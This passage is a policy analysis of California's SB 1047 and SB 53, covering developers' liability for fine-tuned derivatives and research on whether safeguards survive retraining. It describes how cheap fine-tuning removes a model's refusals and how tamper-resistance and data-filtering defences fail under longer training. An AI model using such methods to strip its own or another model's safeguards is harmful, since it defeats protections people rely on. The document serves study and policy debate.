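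Writing by the bill's supporters points to that meaning. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer was still responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. Calvin's overview stated only that the person who did such fine-tuning had no obligations, which is true on either reading.

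Law firms described the clause in conflicting ways, which left it unclear whether a $1 million fine-tune counted as a derivative. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the literal wording without comment. Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which is the test for a covered model. Pillsbury (2024) listed any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative, with no threshold. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) described derivatives as including copies "whether or not they have been modified".

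None of these writers mentioned the gap, and apparently no other commentator did at the time. The gap is an interpretation of the bill's text, and it played no known part in the debate.

A court could have narrowed the gap by relying on another part of the definition, which also counted a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, with no condition about cost. People normally run models inside other software, so a cheap fine-tune built into a chatbot would have qualified. A file of fine-tuned weights on a download site might not have, because nobody had yet combined it with anything. But if adding software were enough, even a fine-tune above the thresholds could be a derivative, and those thresholds would have little effect.

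A more direct answer is that the bill instructs courts to interpret it liberally "to effectuate its purposes," and the literal reading defeats those purposes. Under that reading, the original developer is responsible for an untouched copy and for a $20 million fine-tune, but not for anything between them. The literal reading could even have exempted a developer's own product. Companies usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, and if that work counted as fine-tuning under the bill and cost $5 million, the released version would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative.

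A judge would still have had to decide how to replace the clause. Changing "exceeds" to "does not exceed" would have covered cheap fine-tunes but not those that cost more than $10 million and used less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Ignoring the clause would have covered both groups but missed the large, inexpensive runs that falling prices would make possible. The only reading without a gap is that every fine-tuned copy of a covered model is a derivative unless it is itself a covered model.

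That is probably what a court would have decided. But a developer would have had good reason to insist on the literal wording, because the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, which would have been at least $10 million for any covered model trained from scratch. The Government Operations Agency could not have corrected the wording by regulation, because it had power over only the operations thresholds.

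## The dispute over holding original developers responsible for modified models, 2024

Under the enrolled SB 1047, an original developer stayed responsible for modified copies of its model unless someone else had fine-tuned a copy heavily enough to become its developer. The bill's text doesn't fit either side's description of this rule very well. Opponents called it a duty to guarantee what strangers would do, while supporters called it ordinary negligence law with added documentation requirements.

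### What the original developer owed for derivatives

The enrolled text, which Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before it began training a model. The protocol had to include a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant disasters of the kind listed in the February text, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million of damage.

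The protocol also had to describe how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer therefore had to consider what the model could do after someone trained it to stop refusing requests, not just test the version it planned to release.

Before release, the developer had to assess the model's ability to cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put in place safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling such harm. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative would do so.

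For a company that published its model's weights, the decision to publish would have mattered most, because the company could not have changed the copies already on other people's computers. It would still have had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year.

The bill took some account of this by limiting several duties to derivatives that the developer controlled.

| Duty | Derivatives outside the developer's control |
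|---|---|
| Test for risks from later modification | Included |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Included |
| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Included |
| Make harmful actions traceable to the derivative | Included, as far as reasonably possible |
| Protect against theft and tampering | Excluded |
| Be able to shut it down | Excluded |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Excluded |

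The limit on incident reports is harder to justify than the limit on shutdown, because an original developer can report an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer even though it cannot shut that copy down. If company A had learned that someone was using a fine-tuned copy of its model to prepare an attack, the bill would probably not have required the company to tell the state.

### How the state could enforce these duties

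Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's safety provisions. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, earlier versions had based the penalty on all development costs except labour.

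For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $120 million, the limits would have been $12 million and $36 million. A court could also have awarded damages, punitive damages and legal fees, which after a disaster could have been far larger than the penalty. The Attorney General could have asked for an injunction before any harm occurred, but with an open-weight model it could only have stopped the developer from distributing more copies.

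To win, the state would usually have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The August amendments substituted this standard for "reasonable assurance", and Calvin explained it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The bill listed four relevant factors:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models;
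- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of the four was conclusive. The comparison with other developers could have been awkward for open-weight companies, because the bill did not specify whether a court should compare them with each other or with companies that kept their weights private and could block misuse as it happened.

The state also had to connect the harm to the developer, because the bill covered only harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative had caused or materially enabled. The bill did not define "materially enabled", and its supporters explained the phrase in slightly different ways. Calvin wrote that if a bad actor made a safe model dangerous by modifying it, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be liable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section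 Summary* predicted that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Mowshowitz thought that "materially" also required a significant contribution.

These readings could lead to different results when a model gives real but replaceable help. If a model let an attacker finish in a week what would otherwise have taken three months, the developer could argue under a but-for test that the attack would have happened anyway, only later. The developer would probably lose if the test required only a significant contribution.

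A separate exclusion applied to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A company therefore could not have excused dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's covered model provided the same ones.

Finally, the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted this liability to someone else in return for access to the developer's products. An open-weight licence could still have prohibited cyberattacks, but it could not have made downloaders pay the original developer's penalties.

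### A cyberattack with a modified model

Suppose company A trains a model for $120 million, teaches it to refuse to help with hacking, and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $100 fine-tuning a copy until it no longer refuses, then uses it to attack several electricity companies and causes $800 million of damage. The attacker committed serious crimes but has no duties under SB 1047, because the fine-tuning is far below the thresholds for becoming a developer. The Attorney General then sues company A.

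| What the state must prove | Likely evidence | A's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's copy is a derivative of A's covered model | Training records and a comparison of the weights | The fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, so the literal definition leaves the copy out |
| A broke one of its duties | Weak tests, ignored warnings, better practice at other companies | A tested a version without refusals and reasonably judged the risk acceptable |
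| The model materially enabled the attack | Files and logs from the attacker's computers | The attacker could have done the same with other tools |
| A's violation caused the damage | Proper tests would have stopped the release | A careful developer would have released the model too |

The attacker's crime would not by itself have been a defence, because the bill's duties existed to guard against this kind of misuse. The case would have depended mostly on what A did before release.

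If A had tested only the version that refused to help, the state would have had a strong case. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals is one of the cheapest and most obvious modifications, and the bill listed the removal of safeguards. If A had instead removed the refusals itself, given the modified model to experienced security testers, and found that it sped up routine work but could not break into industrial control systems, A would have had a good chance of winning. Reasonable care depends on what a company knew or should have known at the time, and a bad outcome does not prove that the company was careless.

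The case is hardest if A found that the stripped model could carry out such attacks, knew of no safeguard that would survive fine-tuning, and published the weights anyway because it expected them to help defenders more than attackers. A might not have breached its duty over safeguards, since it isn't careless to omit a safeguard that doesn't exist. The state would instead have relied on the release ban, and a court would have had to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable".

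The bill's cyberattack clause covered attacks that a model conducted itself or for which it provided "precise instructions". If A's model had only polished the grammar of fraudulent emails, A could have argued that the bill did not address that kind of risk.

SB 1047 would have left other laws in place. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so the electricity companies could have sued A for negligence with or without the bill. With the bill in force, they could also have used A's published protocol and audit report as evidence.

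### Could a developer foresee or block modifications?

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Chamber's comments on an earlier draft, in which the Chamber argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee every harmful use, "let alone block" it. In an August opinion article, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li similarly wrote that developers, particularly "budding coders and entrepreneurs", cannot predict every possible use of their models.

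Some opponents went further and claimed the bill demanded certainty. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, written about an earlier version, claimed that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the level of confidence the bill required as one of the four most significant points that opponents misrepresented. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also told Li that her account of liability did not match his understanding of the bill.

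By the end of August, the claim about certainty was wrong. The bill required developers to take reasonable care against a short list of disasters. Mowshowitz pointed out that they did not have to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. Li's reference to budding coders was also misplaced, since the bill's safety duties applied only to people who had spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning.

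But the Chamber had combined two complaints, and the amendments dealt with only one of them. Foreseeing dangerous modifications in general is not difficult, since any developer that publishes weights knows that someone will try to remove the model's refusals, even if it cannot know who or when. Blocking that modification is much harder. The Assembly committee had doubted that an original developer could guarantee its model's safety after other people fine-tuned it, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in Understanding AI that researchers had easily removed safeguards this way.

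The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," so developers no longer had to guarantee that their safeguards would work. But if a model was dangerous without its refusals and nothing could keep them in place, the only way to take reasonable care might still have been to keep the weights private.

In a June letter to Wiener, Meta made the more practical objection that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", since there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests it required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, made unclear requirements a central complaint in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. At a July event that Lee attended, Ng said he would have a hard time knowing how to comply.

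Mowshowitz saw the flexible standard as an advantage for developers, who could choose their own tests. He argued that the alternatives were a government checklist or strict liability, under which a developer is liable for harm however careful it was. This defence of the standard is reasonable in general but less convincing for open-weight models. Courts often judge care by what others in the same business do, and in July 2024 even the most powerful open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, was below the bill's threshold. No company had yet established how to test a larger one before publishing its weights. The August amendments added the four factors, and the Government Operations Agency was to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks from models and derivatives, but not until January 1, 2027, a year after the penalties for harmful violations would become available.

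### Does liability belong only to the wrongdoer?

Many opponents wanted the law to punish people who misused AI and leave model development alone. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of opponents, acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments in good faith. The signatories still considered the bill fundamentally flawed because "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They quoted eight members of California's congressional delegation, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users did with their products.

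Wiener answered this argument on the Lawfare podcast, in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). He agreed that the law should punish anyone who used a model to do something terrible, but said it should also require developers to design models to reduce the risk where they reasonably could. He said the two were "not mutually exclusive". He added that some people who asked legislators to regulate how models are used were also opposing bills that did so.

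Wiener was right that a law can hold both parties responsible, and there are good reasons not to rely on the wrongdoer alone. Someone who causes $800 million of damage can rarely pay for it and may live in a country that will not extradite them. A person willing to attack a power grid is unlikely to worry about a civil penalty. The original developer is often the only party that could have acted before the attack and could be taken to court by the state afterward.

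Li wrote that the bill would hold liable both "the party responsible and the original developer". But the original developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of its duties and the state could connect that failure to the harm.

Mozilla (2024), in a letter with the open-source AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, proposed a more useful principle, that responsibility should be proportionate to each party's ability to cause or mitigate harm. Although Mozilla opposed the bill, much of the enrolled text is consistent with that principle. Before release, the original developer knows the model best and can test it, add safeguards or withhold it, and the bill made the developer responsible for those decisions. After release, the developer can do little, and the bill did not require it to shut down other people's copies.

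The bill fits the principle less well in its treatment of fine-tuners. A company could have spent $9 million turning someone else's covered model into an autonomous hacking tool without taking on any safety duties under the bill. The original developer would have had to plan for the result, even though the company would have known exactly what it had changed and why. Neither side had much reason to dwell on this, because the sponsors had promised to leave small fine-tuners alone and most opponents wanted fewer duties for everyone.

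Supporters also argued that the bill created little new liability. Wiener told Frazier that people could already sue AI developers, and that developers' potential liability under existing law was "profoundly broader" than under SB 1047. Mowshowitz agreed that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would already face lawsuits and probably lose them.

They were right about the general standard but understated what the bill would have changed for modified models. In an ordinary negligence case, company A could have argued that it owed the electricity companies no duty to stop a stranger from retraining its model, and courts had hardly begun to consider that question. SB 1047 would have settled it beforehand, at least in suits by the Attorney General, by requiring A to test for such modifications and take reasonable care against their consequences. Opponents therefore had reason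 to see the bill as more than a restatement of existing law.

### Would companies have stopped publishing large models?

Meta complained that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and would discourage a key way for small businesses to compete. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that smaller companies had access to advanced models because larger companies had made them available. She argued that if the law held original developers liable for someone else's misuse, their natural response would be to stop releasing open models.

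Lee explained how this could happen even if regulators did not want to stop open releases. Meta trained its models to refuse dangerous requests but probably could not stop others from removing those refusals. If a law could plausibly be read to impose millions of dollars of liability, a company's lawyers will usually advise it to avoid the risk. For Meta, that would have meant keeping its largest models private.

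Legislators largely resolved two parts of the wider complaint by amending the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, warning of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". Brookings counts this among the real problems with the May 16 version. The fine-tuning thresholds ended that liability for very large modifications, which Wiener said made the result "effectively someone else's model". However, the bill never set a time limit. Someone could have fine-tuned a model years after its release, using methods that did not exist when its developer tested it. The developer would then have had to argue in court that it had no reason to expect those methods.

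The other complaint was about the "kill switch". Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could delete, and she expected this to devastate open-source work and academic research. The June 5 text gave some grounds for concern because its definition of a full shutdown extended to copies on computers held by anyone who operated a large computing cluster, with a confusing exception for some licensed copies. The Assembly committee's amendments later that month limited the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled, and the enrolled text added the same limit for covered models. By the time Li's article appeared on August 6, her objection no longer applied to downloaded models. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, wrote in Fortune (2024) that its drafters had excluded these models specifically so that open-source developers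 could comply.

Li made a stronger argument when she said that universities depend on open-weight models. Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not apply to academics, because no university would spend enough to reach its thresholds. But he accepted that it could affect them indirectly if companies withheld models they would otherwise have used. Mozilla had a similar concern about the whole industry, which it feared would become even more concentrated in a few large companies (*Statement on SB 1047*, 2024).

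Supporters answered this objection in different ways. Wiener said that he supported open source and that the bill did not ban it. Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not consider it good in all circumstances. He pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in breach of its terms of use, and that nobody could recall. SB 1047 would not have addressed that case because it did not involve critical harm as the bill defined it. The example does support his narrower point that a developer must consider misuse before publishing a model, since it cannot recall the model afterward.

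Mowshowitz told Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." He thought the bill would block an open release only if the model substantially increased the risk of catastrophe and its developer could not take reasonable care to reduce that risk.

This reply works only if courts and company lawyers could reliably tell those models from the rest. Lee doubted that they could, and he asked whether a company would be allowed to defend a release by arguing that its benefits outweighed its risks. Mowshowitz later wrote that reasonable care "absolutely does balance costs versus benefits", which is how courts generally understand it. But the bill's four factors covered only the developer's safety work, not the benefits of a release. A judge could still have considered those benefits, since the list was not exclusive, but a cautious lawyer advising Meta in 2025 could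 not have been sure that a judge would.

The dispute also reflected a larger disagreement about how dangerous future models would be. Lee noted that Dan Hendrycks, who led the sponsor Center for AI Safety Action Fund, put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years at 80 percent. Someone who shares that estimate will accept the loss of some harmless open models to prevent one catastrophic release, while someone who expects large models to cause ordinary crimes and bring large benefits will not. Narrowing the bill through amendments could not settle this disagreement. The amendments also did not satisfy Mozilla, which still opposed the bill after working with Wiener's office.

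### The truck-maker comparison

Lee compared an open-weight developer to a truck manufacturer. A criminal can turn a truck into a bomb by filling it with fertiliser and diesel fuel. If the law required manufacturers to certify that nobody would use their trucks for critical harms, they might be unable to comply, and Lee argued that it would be crazy to effectively ban trucks for that reason.

The comparison identifies a real problem with judging a general-purpose product by its worst use. It was also fairer to the bill when Lee made it in July than a month later. The July version still required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" and certify their compliance. The August amendments instead required reasonable care, a standard truck manufacturers already have to meet.

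The causation test weakens the comparison further. A bomber who cannot get one company's truck can use another company's or a van, so a manufacturer could show that its product made no real difference. An AI developer could use the same defence if its model offered only help that was easy to find elsewhere, but not if the model provided a rare skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a power company's control system.

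For a model of that kind, the fertiliser is a better comparison than the truck. It supplies the destructive power, and governments restrict the sale of some explosive ingredients even though farmers and mining companies have legitimate uses for them. Sellers do not have to guarantee what every customer will do, but they may have to check buyers' identities or refuse a suspicious order. An open-weight developer cannot take these precautions, because anyone can copy the weights once they are released. The developer also cannot recall those copies, as a manufacturer can recall a defective truck. And while each truck can carry only one bomb, thousands of people could use the same modified model at once.

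Lee pointed out that models that help people attack computer systems can also help others find and repair the weaknesses, and that the defensive uses might vastly outweigh the offensive ones. Trucks offer no comparable protection against truck bombs, so the comparison understates the possible value of an open-weight model as well as its possible danger. Whether the danger or the value matters more depends on what the particular model can do, which the bill's testing duties were meant to establish.

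### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by the cost and amount of computation used to develop them. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so.

He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

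Newsom still supported some regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He also called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for "bad actors".

In his veto message, Newsom does not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open-weight models. He also does not discuss whether an original developer should be liable for what others do with its model, although opponents had spent months urging a veto partly on that ground. His preference for considering how people use a system resembles the opponents' argument that the law should regulate misuse. But a law that addressed his concern about small models would cover more developers, possibly including some who fine-tune models cheaply.

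The liability dispute may have influenced the governor, and he may have chosen not to mention it in his veto message. But legislators who read the message for guidance on a new bill would have learned that he disliked thresholds based only on size, not who he thought should be responsible for a modified model. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity and said he looked forward to engaging with the governor's AI safety working group the following year.

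## Evidence on whether a developer can protect a model against later fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

Much of the liability dispute turned on a factual question that the veto left open, whether an original developer can do anything before release that still works after others retrain the model. Researchers already knew in 2024 that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo refusal training. Since then, they have tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of models from the start and training finished models to resist tampering.

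### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous text before the initial training so that the model never learns it, whereas refusal training teaches a model not to share what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used a list of biological keywords and removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main training stage. A version in which a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents used less than 1 percent of the total training compute.

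The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46 percent on the original test just by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where a model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

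The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text, in 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The models resisted throughout, more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard called circuit breaking. Ordinary customers might therefore remove a safeguard of that kind by accident.

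O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting good training data to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were weaker than other open models of similar size. A multiple-choice test also does not show whether someone could build a weapon.

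Filtering also failed to stop models from answering questions about dangerous information in a passage they were given, as a search tool might provide. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering seems to suit precise scientific knowledge better than general behaviour, such as a willingness to produce toxic text. It would probably be harder to apply to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill.

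### Later tests of filtering

Experiments in 2026 support the finding that protection from filtering training data lasts longer than protection from safeguards added afterward, but the advantage varies widely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared filtering with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In the largest model, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many training tokens after filtering out individual medical tokens as after unlearning. It took only 1.5 times as many after filtering out whole documents, which is closer to the method in *Deep Ignorance*.

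The clearest evidence against relying on filtering comes from protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The larger models became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then brought the filtered models level with unfiltered models of the same size. Even in the most expensive case, this took only 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or $47 to $79 of computing.

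Maiwald and colleagues also priced one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. They treat a run of that size as enough to reverse the filtering if the attacker already has suitable data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Durability matters in practice because some developers have cited filtering as a justification for publishing weights.

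In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by interrupting initial training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text, the unwanted subject. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this protection, against 0.10 million for filtering alone. This twentyfold gain grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the text used in the model's initial training, and fine-tuning undid every method the researchers tested.

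These token counts are not directly comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which looks far better, because the two studies used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did, while O'Brien's team tested whether its models could answer specialised questions. A model may pick up a subject's style and vocabulary long before it can answer hard questions about it.

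### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove, usually by simulating an attack during safety training. Developers of these methods have often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. Outside testers have typically found that the best methods last only several hundred steps, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

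Hossain and colleagues built a common test to settle such disagreements. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (specific, convincing help), counting an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it.

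One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, a loss few developers would accept. The team rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some did better against a weak attack. Booster, for example, reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

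Longer training also weakens defences. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran 72 attacks on models with six representative defences, and continued training past the point where earlier tests had stopped. Every attack left the model more harmful than it was at release. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models tested, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. A defence may therefore deter a casual user, but a developer could not promise that it would stop someone willing to train for longer.

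### OpenAI's test of modified copies

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would get past its safeguards and tested what they could then do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private copies of the model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They modeled an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

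Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then compared the modified copies with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. A model reaches that level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

| Area | Result for the modified copy |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on three |
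| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same as o3 on average |
| Hacking competitions | Worse than o3 |
| Simulated attacks on networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified copies did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because successive releases could each add a little risk until open models became dangerous.

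The study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Its training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were simple. The researchers also acknowledged that more pre-training, perhaps on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have added abilities that their method did not.

METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, but criticised it for not publishing clear criteria for High capability.

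The review also identified a case the test did not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result for others to build on. Under SB 1047, the original developer of a covered model would have remained responsible for the start-up's version unless the retraining passed the bill's thresholds.

### How far the tests fall short of SB 1047's threshold

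The table compares SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with the amounts of further training in these studies. The figures for the two language-model experiments use the usual formula, 6 × weights × tokens. The last row converts OpenAI's assumed budget at $1 per 10^18 operations because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used.

| Study | Further training | Operations | SB 1047's threshold is larger by |
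|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER*, 1 billion weights | Undone after 2.09 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^16 | 2.3 billion times |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion weights | Withstood 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^19 | 2.4 million times |
| Protein models, 3 billion weights | Undone for $47 to $79 | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 | 1.3 to 2.1 million times |
| OpenAI's assumed attacker | $1 million to $10 million | 10^24 to 10^25 | 3 to 30 times |

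The first three rows exaggerate the gap somewhat, because each token takes more operations in a larger model. It is fairer to compare fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training compute, which was about 0.055 percent in *Deep Ignorance*. If a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations could withstand the same share, it would resist about 6.7 × 10^22 operations of fine-tuning, which would cost around $67,000. SB 1047's threshold would still be 450 times higher.

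Nobody knows whether the share would stay the same in such a large model. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover, while Maiwald's team found the opposite when its protein models predicted missing parts of sequences.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, pre-trained its recent open-weight model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, with 41 billion weights active for each one, which comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A downstream developer could have used more than twice that much compute without reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25. With that much training, it could teach a model a whole subject that the original developer had left out. No safeguard in these studies comes close to withstanding that, and it is hard to see how one could.

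### What a careful developer could do

Testing a modified copy before release is feasible, at least for a company that can afford to train a covered model. Even if OpenAI had spent the entire budget it assumed an attacker would have, the test would have cost less than a tenth of SB 1047's $100 million threshold for a covered model. The test is also useful whether or not any safeguard survives, because it measures how dangerous the model is without one.

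Few developers have reported doing this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such pre-release tests. Thinking Machines has since done the same for Inkling. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a worst-case fine-tuning study and tests by four outside organisations, and concludes that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

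The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case tests under fine-tuning as necessary before open release. A developer that skipped the test would now struggle to argue that nobody knew how to do it, although two companies are too few to establish an industry custom.

No developer could test all the fine-tuning possible below SB 1047's threshold. A single trial at the threshold would cost about $30 million, and different attackers would train for different purposes. In its model card, OpenAI proposed a more workable standard, that developers test "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could feasibly modify a model. A court applying a duty of reasonable care would probably have required something similar. The hard part would have been deciding whether that range included retraining by a well-funded company as well as a criminal's $100 fine-tuning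 run.

Developers can also filter training data, and the classifier version in *Deep Ignorance* took little compute. A developer could reasonably use filtering to make misuse slower and more dependent on specialised data, but it would be careless to treat it as proof that a model will stay safe. Light filtering may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Training methods meant to preserve refusals are even less proven, and a developer could hardly be negligent for leaving out one that ruins the model's general abilities.

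If tests show that a modified copy would be dangerous, the developer's most dependable precaution is to keep the weights private and offer fine-tuning only on its own servers. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines offered its next model for fine-tuning through its own service on November 5, 2026, and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety tests were complete. This delay gives testers time to find a problem while the company can still withhold the weights.

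## SB 53 and counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on regulating the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that the bill would devastate open-source work, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. Wiener said his new bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations.

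### What the working group recommended

The group saw practical advantages in a compute threshold. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, and companies that run computing facilities may be able to verify it. But compute is a weak guide to risk because it does not reflect how people distribute and use a model. Legislators may also have to revise the threshold often as algorithms improve, and the group noted the "complex accounting" that distillation and synthetic training data require. It concluded that legislators should not use compute alone, and that a threshold might work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve closer attention.

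The group wrote little more than a footnote about downstream modification. It suggested that policymakers might want different obligations for the initial developer and for "an entity downstream that modifies the model". It said that addressing derivative models was essential to keeping regulation proportionate, but it did not propose specific obligations for either one.

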